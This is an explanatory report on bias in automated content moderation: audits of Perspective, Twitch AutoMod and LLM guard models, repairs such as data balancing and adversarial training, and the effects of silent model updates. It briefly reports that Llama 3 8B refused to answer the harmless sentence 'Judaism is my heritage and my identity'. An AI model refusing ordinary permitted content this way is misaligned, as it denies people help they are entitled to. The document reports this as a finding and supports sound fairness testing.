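Kumar and colleagues found the same division in Perspective when they compared its scores with people's ratings. Among comments that Perspective scored high and people rated low, 82% contained profanity, such as "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Among comments that Perspective scored low and people rated toxic, the largest category was attacks on a group, at 39%. Another 9% were threats, including one that used no rude words but described killing people with exhaust fumes.

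To find which words caused the errors, Hartmann's team hid different words in a misclassified text, sent each version to the service, and calculated how much each word had contributed to the score. For OpenAI's service, the words that contributed most to false positives on ToxiGen included "gay", "Muslim" and "Chinese". For Google's, 26 of the 50 most influential words were identity terms. Hateful texts that the services missed often contained pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" or "health", which lowered the score. Unrecognized insulting nicknames also caused misses, including 15% of those the researchers examined for Amazon's service.

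Keyword filters protect some groups less than others. Twitch seems to delete certain messages before they reach AutoMod. Most of these messages contained particular slurs, and the N-word appeared in them nearly 800 times. In one test on two datasets, this earlier filter accounted for 37.4% of the hate against Black people that Twitch caught, but only 8.6% of the hate it caught against Muslims and 6.1% against Jewish people. Abuse that relies on insinuation is even harder to catch with a keyword list. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) assembled ten categories of text, including sexual harassment, that fit Jigsaw's definition of toxicity but that Perspective largely failed to detect.

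### Thresholds, disputed labels and real traffic

Companies can object that an audit used the wrong threshold. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most Perspective users set the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, and that it was focusing on false positives in that range. At 0.7, a site would not have flagged AlgorithmWatch's sentence about a Black woman, which scored 32%. The objection holds for that sentence but not for the German comment by a gay man, which scored 71%.

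A high threshold also makes a classifier miss more hateful texts. Hartmann's team apparently counted a text as flagged if it scored above 0.5, and Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. At 0.7 it would have missed at least as many. A lower threshold would help, since Perspective's AUC of 0.83 on this set means it usually ranked hateful texts above harmless ones. But it would also produce more false positives, including the kind that Jigsaw's high thresholds avoid. If an audit reports both error rates at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each site can compare the errors it would get at those thresholds.

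For AutoMod the objection hardly arises, because the auditors used the levels that Twitch offers its streamers.

Another objection is that the dataset's labels may be wrong. If a harmless text is labeled hateful, a service that correctly lets it through is counted as producing a false negative. Two members of Hartmann's team checked for such errors by reading 928 apparent false positives and 1,086 apparent false negatives. They judged that, depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the false positives were in fact hateful and 7% to 12% of the false negatives were not. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%.

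That makes small differences between services meaningless but doesn't explain the large ones. The two readers rejected or doubted 23% of Perspective's misses. If the same share applies to ToxiGen, leaving those texts out lowers Perspective's miss rate from 75% to about 70%.

Better labels would not end all disputes either. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), which reanalyses ratings that Kumar's team collected, notes that a comment can be harmless to one group of readers and toxic to another. An audit can deal with this by reporting results separately for different groups of raters. A test that swaps one term avoids much of the problem because it needs no labels.

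The last objection is that test texts differ from real traffic. Even a test on real comments can misrepresent how often flags are wrong if half of the comments are toxic. In a balanced set from Civil Comments, Perspective flagged 3.3% of the harmless texts and 79.1% of the toxic ones, so only about 4% of its flags were wrong. But usually only 8% of comments on that platform are toxic. With the same error rates, Perspective would flag 63 toxic comments and 30 harmless ones in every 1,000, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

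An auditor can report how a service treats certain kinds of text, but needs to know how common those kinds are on a site to estimate how many people it has wrongly silenced. The site's managers can supply that information, and a company that criticizes an audit for lacking it usually has the data.

### What an outsider cannot see

Auditors often cannot tell which version of a model they have tested. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Perspective did not disclose the date of their current models. Hartmann's team ran their main tests in the spring and got consistent results when they repeated them in the summer, but a vendor can change a model at any time.

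An outsider may not even know the order of a platform's moderation steps. Shukla's team discovered that Twitch had a filter that runs before AutoMod only because some messages appeared in neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue. Twitch also kept banning the researchers' accounts, so they had to create about 30. *Whose Judgments Count?* notes that platforms rarely reveal who their moderators are, or how much weight their automated systems give to the judgements of moderators, paid raters and users. Without the scores of real posts and the thresholds that sites apply, an outsider cannot measure what happens to users after a post is flagged.

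Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. The rules for requesting this data took effect in October 2025. A researcher could ask for a sample of removed posts, which can't be obtained by querying the system.

The right covers the platforms but not the companies that sell them classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues noted in early 2025 that Google had to give researchers access as a very large platform, but that Jigsaw had no such duty for Perspective. The October 2025 rules set out how to apply for data but did not extend the law to such vendors, so in late 2026 anyone who wants to examine a vendor's model still has to query it from outside. Researchers can query Perspective only until 31 December. After that, anyone checking an audit of it will have to rely on the texts and scores the auditors saved.

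## Correcting the model and checking that the correction lasts

Once developers know why a classifier scores harmless comments about a group too high, they can change the training data, the labels or the way the model learns. A site that only receives the scores can change how it uses them. All these repairs have drawbacks, and some move the errors to another group or replace false positives with missed abuse.

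### Adding harmless examples

If the labels are right but the sample is skewed, the obvious repair is to supply the harmless comments that the sample lacks. Dixon and colleagues wanted each over-represented identity term to have the same share of toxic comments as the dataset as a whole. That aim determines how many harmless examples a term needs:

examples to add = all comments × (share of toxic comments with the term − share of all comments with the term)

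For "gay" this gives 127,820 × (0.03 − 0.005), or about 3,200. The same calculation gives a total of about 4,900 for the nine terms on the team's published list that are over-represented in toxic comments. The team added 4,620, which is close given the rounded percentages, so "gay" probably accounted for about two-thirds of the additions.

Harmless talk-page comments containing "gay" were too rare to collect in the numbers needed, so the team used passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. To check this, the team had 1,000 of the passages labelled, and 99.5% were harmless. The team also matched the added passages by length.

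An encyclopedia passage about gay rights doesn't look much like "I am a gay man", so success was not guaranteed. The team compared the original model with one trained on the extra passages and with a control, which received 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. The control's passages were of roughly the same length, according to Conversation AI's *unintended ml bias analysis*, the notes to the team's code. The team trained each version ten times to allow for chance differences between runs, and tested them all on held-out comments and on the 77,000 template sentences:

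| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Matched passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on held-out comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Summed gap in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Summed gap in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The gap in false positive rates fell by 29% with the matched passages and rose by 5% with the random ones, so extra text alone does not explain the improvement. The gap in false negative rates also fell, by 16%, even though thousands of harmless examples with "gay" could have taught the model to miss abuse of gay people.

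The relative changes are more useful than the totals, whose scale is unclear. No term's gap can exceed 1, so the gaps for 51 terms cannot add up to 74.13. The team may have added the ten runs together. If so, the average term was about 15 percentage points from the overall false positive rate before the repair and about 10 points after it. The team also released a notebook, *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018), which uses three runs of each version and squares the gaps in pinned AUC before adding them. The total is 0.036 for the original, 0.016 after the repair and 0.076 for the control, so the three versions rank in the same order.

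The repair took little effort but was only partial, because false positive rates still varied between terms. The bias test used short sentences containing terms the team already knew about. Later results were also mixed. Perspective's sixth version improved mainly on short comments, and the tweets Twitter added hardly changed the overall spread between words.

### Changing the labels

More examples will not help much if raters keep calling harmless comments toxic. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares automatic repairs with relabelling, using the larger set of tweets from Sap's earlier study of dialect. One automatic method trains a helper model on only a suspect feature, such as the estimated dialect, to push the main model to rely on other evidence. Another keeps only the third of the training tweets that are hardest for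 a model to learn, on the theory that easy examples teach shortcuts.

The team had the language model GPT-3 translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into White-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

| Training method | Harmless tweets in African American English flagged | All tweets by African Americans flagged | All tweets by white people flagged |
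|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Helper model for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| 954 labels changed | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns count all flags, right or wrong, on tweets by people who had stated their race. Relabelling narrowed the gap between the two groups from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Training on the hardest third left it at 5.3, although that method had looked nearly as good as relabelling on dialect.

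Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice. When three of them checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average. They recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect or experts instead, which costs much more because having three people reread each of the 8,260 tweets would take almost 25,000 judgements. The model trained on the relabelled tweets also did slightly worse on the test set, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed toxic tweets and wrong flags) of 91.6 instead of 92.3. But the test labels have the same bias as the original training labels, so some of the answers counted as mistakes may be correct.

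The helper method had worse side effects when the team aimed it at swear words. The false positive rate for tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. The false positive rate for tweets containing harmless identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, which a developer who checked only tweets with swear words would have missed.

### Training the model to ignore the group

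A developer can also try to keep the model from using a group signal, such as dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, did this with adversarial training. One part of their system turns a tweet into numbers, a second uses the numbers to classify the tweet as abusive or not, and a third, the adversary, uses them to predict the dialect. Training alternates between improving the adversary and changing the numbers so that they still help to detect abuse but the adversary can predict the dialect no better than chance. When the researchers gave too much weight to hiding the dialect, the model became bad at detecting abuse.

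On the larger set of tweets, the method reduced the false positive rate for African American English from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On the smaller set, the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Raters had labelled 97% of the African American English tweets in that test set toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. Chance could explain some of the rise in so small a sample, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because the rate did not fall on 20,000 other tweets that the researchers assumed were harmless either (23.7% before, 24.3% after). When dialect and label coincide almost completely, it is hard to make a model ignore the dialect and still predict the label.

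*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* repeated the method with a newer language model and also tested a related method. The adversary's accuracy at guessing the dialect fell from 83% to below 35% in most cases, but the gap in false positives barely changed. An adversary's failure to guess the dialect is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has become fair. The methods worked better once both dialects had the same proportions of hate speech labels in the training data. One method then narrowed the gap in wrong "abusive" labels from 5.8 to 2.7 percentage points, but about a third of that reduction came from more mistakes on White-aligned English.

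A developer can penalise unequal results directly instead of hiding the group. MinDiff, which Misherghi and Greenspan (2020) describe in *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness*, adds a penalty during training when the scores for two sets of examples have different distributions. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) uses the example of a toxic comment filter that should have equal false positive rates across groups. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) reports that a similar penalty significantly narrowed the false positive gap in a product, but warns of possible side effects. The developer needs to know which training comments belong to each group. They also have to check both groups' error rates, since the gap can close because the better-treated group is now treated worse.

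The bluntest method is to replace identity terms such as "gay" and "straight" with the same symbol, so that "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" must get the same score. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) propose this and two other approaches in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. But the replacement also hides which group a hostile comment attacks, and the model may need that information to recognise a stereotype.

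Leaving comments that mention identities out of the training data has a similar effect. Bikkanur and Zorian's model trained almost entirely without them had a lower BNSP AUC for seven of nine groups, a sign that it would miss more abuse of those groups. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found that standard ways of removing gender from word vectors could even make an occupation classifier more biased, because the classifier received the remaining gender information with less noise. A small adjustment to the method fixed this.

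### Choosing between repairs

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tried six repairs on one language model, BERT, using Civil Comments. None reduced bias on every measure and for every kind of group. The table shows the gaps in false positive rates, in percentage points, for two of the repairs:

| Training method | Black and white people | Women and men | Christians, Muslims and Jews |
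|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.5 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Balancing the data, as Dixon's team did | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Adding copies with the identity terms swapped | 5.9 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

Balancing narrowed the gap for religion but widened the other two. Adding swapped copies was the best repair by another measure, the average change in the model's confidence when the identity term is swapped. For race, that change fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points. A developer who tested only by swapping terms would therefore have chosen this repair, even though it made the false positive gap between comments about Black and white people more than ten times as wide.

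These figures compare groups only with one another. If a model wrongly flags comments about Black people and white people equally often, its gap is zero, even if it flags both far more often than comments about the weather. The *WILDS* model came close to this. Comparing each group with the background would reveal the problem.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each identity term contributed to a prediction. This worked well for finding individual biased predictions but was unreliable for picking the fairest of several models. A developer still needs error rates for each group to make that choice.

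### Changing what the site does with the scores

Sites that buy scores from a vendor usually cannot retrain the model, but they can set a separate threshold for comments about one group. Raising the threshold for every comment would let more abuse through. In the earlier example of 14 comments, a threshold of 0.5 for the background and 0.8 for the subgroup would classify every comment correctly.

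That works because the model ranks the group's comments correctly but scores them all too high. It would not have worked for the real short comments about gay people, because Perspective's first version could hardly tell the toxic ones from the harmless ones. The site also has to recognise which comments mention the group, and abusers may discover that adding the word "gay" gets them a more lenient threshold.

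Sites can also send doubtful cases to moderators. They often choose comments with scores near the threshold, but a biased model can also make errors far from it. If a site removes comments above 0.7 and reviews those between 0.6 and 0.7, "I am a gay black woman" at 0.87 is removed without review. A better rule would send every flagged comment with an affected identity term to a moderator. This might not require many staff. If "gay" were as common as on Wikipedia's talk pages, a site with 11,000 comments a day would receive about 55 containing it, and moderators would see only the flagged ones. Moderators will still make mistakes, as Meta's did with the Arabic slurs, and writers will have to wait for a decision.

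If the model cannot separate abuse from ordinary talk about a group, the site should stop using its score to remove comments about that group. It can still use the score to decide which comments moderators read first. The model stays biased, but a high score alone no longer gets a comment removed. Moderators will have more work, or more abuse will stay online until they reach it.

### Testing the repaired model

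A developer can also make a bias less visible without removing it. In April 2018 Rob Speer accused Jigsaw of this in an update to the ConceptNet post, writing that Perspective's public demo now showed lower scores "without fundamentally changing the model". The demo could now label the sentences with "Emily" and "Shaniqua" both as "not toxic", while sites that used the scores would still receive different scores for the two.

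Speer was judging from outside Jigsaw, which did retrain Perspective on extra data. Speer may still have been right about that change to the demo. Anyone checking a repair should compare the raw scores that sites receive before and after it.

The comparison has to include abuse of the group that the repair was meant to help. For each harmless sentence that now passes, the tester needs a hostile one with the same identity term that the classifier should still flag. Current language models can judge the same abuse differently depending on which group it targets. When Wang and Song changed only the group in hateful sentences, Hy4 Preview's verdict changed in 10.5% of the templates, compared with 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

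The tester should also include groups that the repair did not target, because their results may get worse or stay poor, as they did for Black and Asian people in Perspective's sixth version.

Long comments need their own test because developers often repair a model with short texts. The tester can put "I am a gay man" at the beginning, middle and end of a long harmless comment and compare the scores, then do the same with an insult. On Perspective, an insult after the first 501 characters would not affect the score.

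Old complaints belong in the tests for every new version, even when the update has nothing to do with bias. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), moderation models risk "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier abilities when developers adapt them to new policies or threats. Conversation AI suggests plotting each test text's score from the current model against its score from the proposed one. Scores should mostly rise for toxic texts and fall for harmless ones. A harmless text whose score rises is worth reading even if the average has improved.

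Because chance affects training, the developer should train the repaired model several times, as Dixon's team did, but then run these tests on the exact version that will be used. Passing them doesn't prove that the model is unbiased. Jigsaw warned, in guidance on the site where Vasserman's team published its work, that failure to find a bias "only means that the method used to find it failed".

### When the vendor changes the model

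A Perspective model that users had tested could change without their knowledge, because Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce every one. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how updates affected scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with something toxic. Perspective had scored the openings before September 2020, and the team used it to score them again in February 2023.

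This rescoring moved about 10,000 texts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% drop in toxic openings, but its counts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%.

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for an opening about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Openings with the words "black" and "white" were prominent among those that became non-toxic. The largest increases were for openings with slurs and unusual swear words, one of which rose from 0.11 to 0.89. Better handling of unfamiliar words would explain much of this, and it fits the Perspective team's earlier statement that the model had trouble with names outside its vocabulary.

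The effect on ordinary comments was probably smaller. RealToxicityPrompts had selected its full sentences by their old Perspective scores, 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, so the set had unusually many texts that the old model had scored too high. After the update, only 5,228 sentences scored 0.75 or more. Even so, a site with a fixed threshold could have seen its flags drop sharply without any change in what people wrote.

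The updates also changed published results. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had scored each model's output with the version of Perspective in use when the model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, less than six months after HELM's launch. The share of output scored as toxic changed for 13 of the 37 models, causing 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

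The effect of model changes is harder to establish in other research. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) found a rise in incivility when GPT-4.1 rated the texts, but none in Perspective's scores for 234 parties in 26 countries. It attributes the difference to changes in Perspective over time. That could be right if different versions of Perspective scored the earlier and later texts, but the error could also be in GPT-4.1's ratings.

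Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set, a fixed collection of texts that researchers rescore whenever they add a new model to a comparison. A site can rescore such a set every week. At a limit of one query a second, 500 sentences take less than nine minutes. If the scores change, the site should repeat its tests for each group and check its threshold before trusting the new version. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced update, a vendor's documents may describe a model that customers no longer receive, so reading them can't replace these checks.

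Replacing Perspective with another classifier is a bigger change than any version update. Sites that are leaving should score their control set and old complaints before Perspective closes, so they can compare its scores with the replacement's. *Bye Bye Perspective API* comes with an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, but the archive can't include a site's own comments.

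A threshold chosen for Perspective will not carry over to its replacement. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, and a score of 0.8 from another model can mean something quite different. The site has to choose a new threshold on its own labelled comments and then test each group at that threshold. Some replacements can also change without notice, including the moderation model OpenAI offers as "omni-moderation-latest". A site that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep using the version it tested, but it will have to retrain or replace the model itself as slang changes.

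## Testing moderation by large language models

Many sites leaving Perspective are turning to large language models. Perspective learned a single definition of toxicity from labelled comments, and a site that defined toxicity differently could only change the threshold. A language model can read a policy written in ordinary words, such as a rule that bans attacks on people's religion but lets users quote an attack to condemn it. If the rule works badly, the site can rewrite it. Somebody still has to check that the model applies the policy the same way to every group.

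### General models, guard models and scoring services

A site can ask a general model, the kind behind a chatbot, to judge each comment against its policy. It can also use a guard model, which developers have trained to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is closer to Perspective, because it returns scores for a fixed list of categories and the site picks the thresholds. *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit by Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang from November 2026, covers all of these:

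| System | What the site sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general model) | Comment, policy and instructions | A verdict and, on request, an explanation |
| ShieldGemma (guard model) | Comment and policy | The probability that the comment breaks the policy |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | Comment | "Safe" or "unsafe", with categories from a list of 14 hazards |
| WildGuard (guard model) | Comment | Whether it is a harmful request, with no category |
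| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Comment | A score for each category |

A site that finds a bias in GPT-4o or ShieldGemma can reword the policy it gives the model, but with OpenAI's moderation endpoint it can only change the thresholds.

Written policies also have gaps. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers text that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur does neither, so it should pass. ShieldGemma's policy bans racial slurs but allows positive references to a group. It has no rule for a slur that is also a positive reference, so the result depends on the model.

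### Which earlier tests carry over

Template sentences, swapped identity terms and error rates for each group work on language models because they need only texts and verdicts. AUC needs a score, but many language models answer only yes or no. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared 13 models on about 1,400 texts from seven public test sets. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, one of the 13 models, does not provide the probabilities behind its answers, so Hu could not calculate how well those probabilities ranked the model's errors.

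A tester can prompt a model to state its confidence, but the stated confidence is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. Wang and Song found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes. A site that sent only low-confidence verdicts to moderators would miss most of these mistakes.

Models also differ in which mistake they make more often. In Hu's comparison, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. The newer gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 10% and missed 19%. Guard models wrongly flagged fewer harmless texts, but several missed more harm outside the subjects their documentation covers. The texts ranged from chatbot requests to statements about groups, so these are not error rates for any one group. Hu's prompt always listed "flag" as option A, so anyone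 repeating the test should also try it as option B, in case a model tends to choose the first option.

When a site moderates with a large language model, the prompt is part of the classifier. If it rewords the policy in the prompt, it should rerun its tests for each group, as it would after a new model version, and save the exact wording with the results.

Testers need to count refusals separately from "unsafe" verdicts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" because its answer might seem discriminatory. The paper tested the model as a chatbot, but a moderation program that treated every refusal as "unsafe" would hide the sentence.

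Testers should also run the whole system, not just the language model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* explains that large models are often too slow and expensive to check every post, so platforms typically use them only for doubtful cases and let smaller models handle the rest. If a smaller model removes a harmless comment without passing it on, the large model never checks it, even though it might have classified it correctly.

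### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested how large language models handle reclaimed slurs, using 300 social media posts, 100 each for the N-word, a slur for gay men and "bitch". At least five members of the targeted community had judged each post. Chance and Chang used the majority judgment to classify each use as reclaimed or derogatory, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

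The audit compared four moderation systems (OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) with four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). It used Perspective as a baseline, with a threshold of 0.7 on its identity-attack score. The general models were prompted to classify each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. For guard models that cannot output this classification, the audit counted a flag as "derogatory".

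The main measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the community calls 59% of the posts reclaimed and a model calls 50% of them reclaimed. If the model chose at random, the two would agree on about 0.59 × 0.50 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 50% of the posts. If they actually agree on 65%, kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

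Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for "bitch". For the N-word, every system had a negative kappa except Llama 3, which reached 0.04. Training a model for moderation did not reliably help. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it was built on, but Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 scored almost the same.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. It classified 37% of the posts correctly, while labeling every post as reclaimed would have been correct for 59%. A site should therefore not use WildGuard to remove posts containing these words. The result does not show that WildGuard fails at checking requests to chatbots, which is what its developers mainly built it to do.

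Llama Guard 3 assigned much the same hazard categories to reclaimed and derogatory uses of slurs. OpenAI's moderation endpoint often scored reclaimed uses high for hate or harassment, but scored many derogatory uses of "bitch" close to zero for hate.

### What definitions in the prompt changed

Chance and Chang then gave some systems a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 agreed with the community more often, but Llama 3 and WildChat did worse. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their judgements. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*.

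The definitions may not explain the whole difference between the two prompts' results. The longer prompt also included an assumption that the researchers had asked community members to make, that the writer belonged to the group. The short prompt left this out, so the models were given a different question from the people. Adding only that assumption to the short prompt would separate its effect from that of the definitions.

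The results for OpenAI's endpoint are harder to use. *Policy Over Purpose* describes the endpoint as a service that returns scores, but also reports explanations the endpoint supposedly wrote and improvements after prompting. The paper does not say how it obtained either.

Adding a line to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation raised its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use from 0.45 to 0.64. But the line also lowered the violation scores the model gave, by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model became more likely to miss abuse. This kind of leniency raises F1 when most of the posts are reclaimed. For example, a program that called every post reclaimed would get 0.74.

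Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma became no better at telling the two uses apart. Scores fell more for reclaimed posts, which casts some doubt on that conclusion, although scores already close to 1 may have been harder to lower. Comparing ShieldGemma's AUC under the two policies would show whether it improved.

### When community members disagree

The 300 posts come from an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026). Six people labelled the posts with the N-word, six labelled those with the anti-gay slur, and nine labelled those with "bitch". All 21 belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word in the posts they labelled. The team recruited them through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers and does not present them as representative.

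They often disagreed. The study measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but allows for more than two raters and missing answers. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high, and no question in the study got above 0.33:

| Question | N-word | Anti-gay slur | "Bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Is it reclaimed, if the writer is a member? | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
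| Should a model report it, if the writer is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Should a model report it, if the writer is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Some disagreements came from what people knew. Two annotators read the same joke about a "lemonade moment" differently because only one connected it with Beyoncé. Others came from personal feelings about a word. One trans interviewee did not use the anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense because they felt it belonged more to gay men who are not trans.

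This affects how to interpret the November audit, which took its labels from the question in the second row. For the N-word, community members agreed with one another no more than they would by chance. Their majority vote is partly luck, so even a very good model could not reliably match it. The near-zero kappas for the N-word are therefore weak evidence that the models misunderstand Black speakers in particular. WildGuard's result is less affected, because the model flagged every post that the majority considered reclaimed, however narrow that majority was.

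The audit also counted every use as derogatory unless it was reclaimed, but some posts used "bitch" to mean a dog, or the anti-gay slur in its British sense of a cigarette.

The researchers chose posts that Detoxify, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. The collection therefore contains few posts with scores in between, and error rates measured on it do not apply to ordinary posts.

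Testers can still use labels even though annotators often disagree. In only 11% to 13% of posts did all the annotators for a slur agree on whether its use was reclaimed, but those posts can serve as tests that a model must pass. For the other posts, testers can keep every vote and compare the model's score with the share of people who would report the post. If opinion is evenly split, the site has to choose a rule.

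Some of the information a classifier lacks is not in the text, such as who wrote it. Annotators were generally less willing to report posts with the N-word or the anti-gay slur if they thought the writer belonged to the group the slur targets. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report each post with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the N-word, the average difference was 0.42 when the writer was assumed to be Black and 0.14 when not, so Perspective scored these posts roughly as if outsiders had written them. The comparison treats Perspective's scores as probabilities, which they are not, but the gap between the two figures is large. The researchers oppose having software guess a writer's identity because it would increase surveillance. An appeal form would let writers explain themselves without such guessing, but only after the post has been taken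 down.

### Perspective as filter and grader of language models

A site that replaces Perspective with a language model may still have Perspective's errors, because developers have used Perspective to build and evaluate language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* sorted most of its 241 papers by how they used the tool. In 29, researchers used it to filter training text for language models, and in 61 they used it to grade language models, usually by scoring their output.

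Developers filter training data by scoring a large collection of text with a classifier and discarding whatever it flags. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this with Perspective. Suppose a collection has a million harmless pages, 10,000 of which mention gay people, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of those and 2% of the rest. The filter removes 2,000 harmless pages that mention gay people, and their share of the harmless pages falls from 1% to about 0.8%. A model trained on the filtered text has fewer ordinary examples from which to learn that "gay" is usually just a description.

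The review cites Xu and colleagues (2021) as evidence that such filtering disproportionately removes African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. According to the review, this leaves models worse at understanding the communities concerned.

Testing a model with the same tool can then hide the damage. If Perspective scores harmless sentences about gay people too high, a model that never mentions gay people will look less toxic than one that writes about them normally. Some developers also trained models on labels derived from Perspective's scores and then tested them with Perspective, so a model that copied its mistakes scored well. Testing with human labels, or at least an unrelated classifier, would avoid this circularity.

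How much of the bias in any current model came from Perspective is unknown. The review describes its own evidence for the loop as qualitative, and developers also use other filters. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four of these filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. They looked at sentences that at least one filter had flagged, and compared those that mention transgender people with those that mention cisgender people (people who are not transgender):

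| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sexual words used as a filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The word list has no connection with Perspective, so a filter can remove more text about one group even without Perspective's training data. A second word list, mostly of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often, at 3.5% against 5.7%.

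These rates would be much lower for ordinary sentences, and they count all flags, including mistaken ones. To see how many flags were justified, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. They would have allowed 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the usual share of mistaken flags is probably lower. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, because two people who allow nearly everything will often agree by chance.

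### Newer models and identity terms

The models in the November audit date from about 2024 and are well behind the best models of December 2026. Tests suggest that newer models flag harmless mentions of groups less often. In Wang and Song's test of September 2026, the differences in false positives between groups came mostly from HateCheck's mix of sentences, but Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash missed more abuse of women than of other groups.

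The models' explanations suggest a reason. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 Preview missed abuse of women, its explanation classed the sentence as personal or as not targeting a group, but classed the same sentence as an attack on a group when it named somebody else. A model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its decision, but it shows an inconsistency that a moderator can check.

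Some of these verdicts are defensible. GLM-5.3-Flash treated a threat to murder "that woman" as an exaggeration about one person, but the same threat against "that trans person" as hate speech. This is defensible because "woman" is the ordinary word for an individual, whereas "trans person" draws attention to the group. A tester who disagrees with HateCheck's label for such sentences should exclude them and check whether the gap remains. Hy4 Preview's verdict that "Women are just so sickening" was acceptable would be harder to defend.

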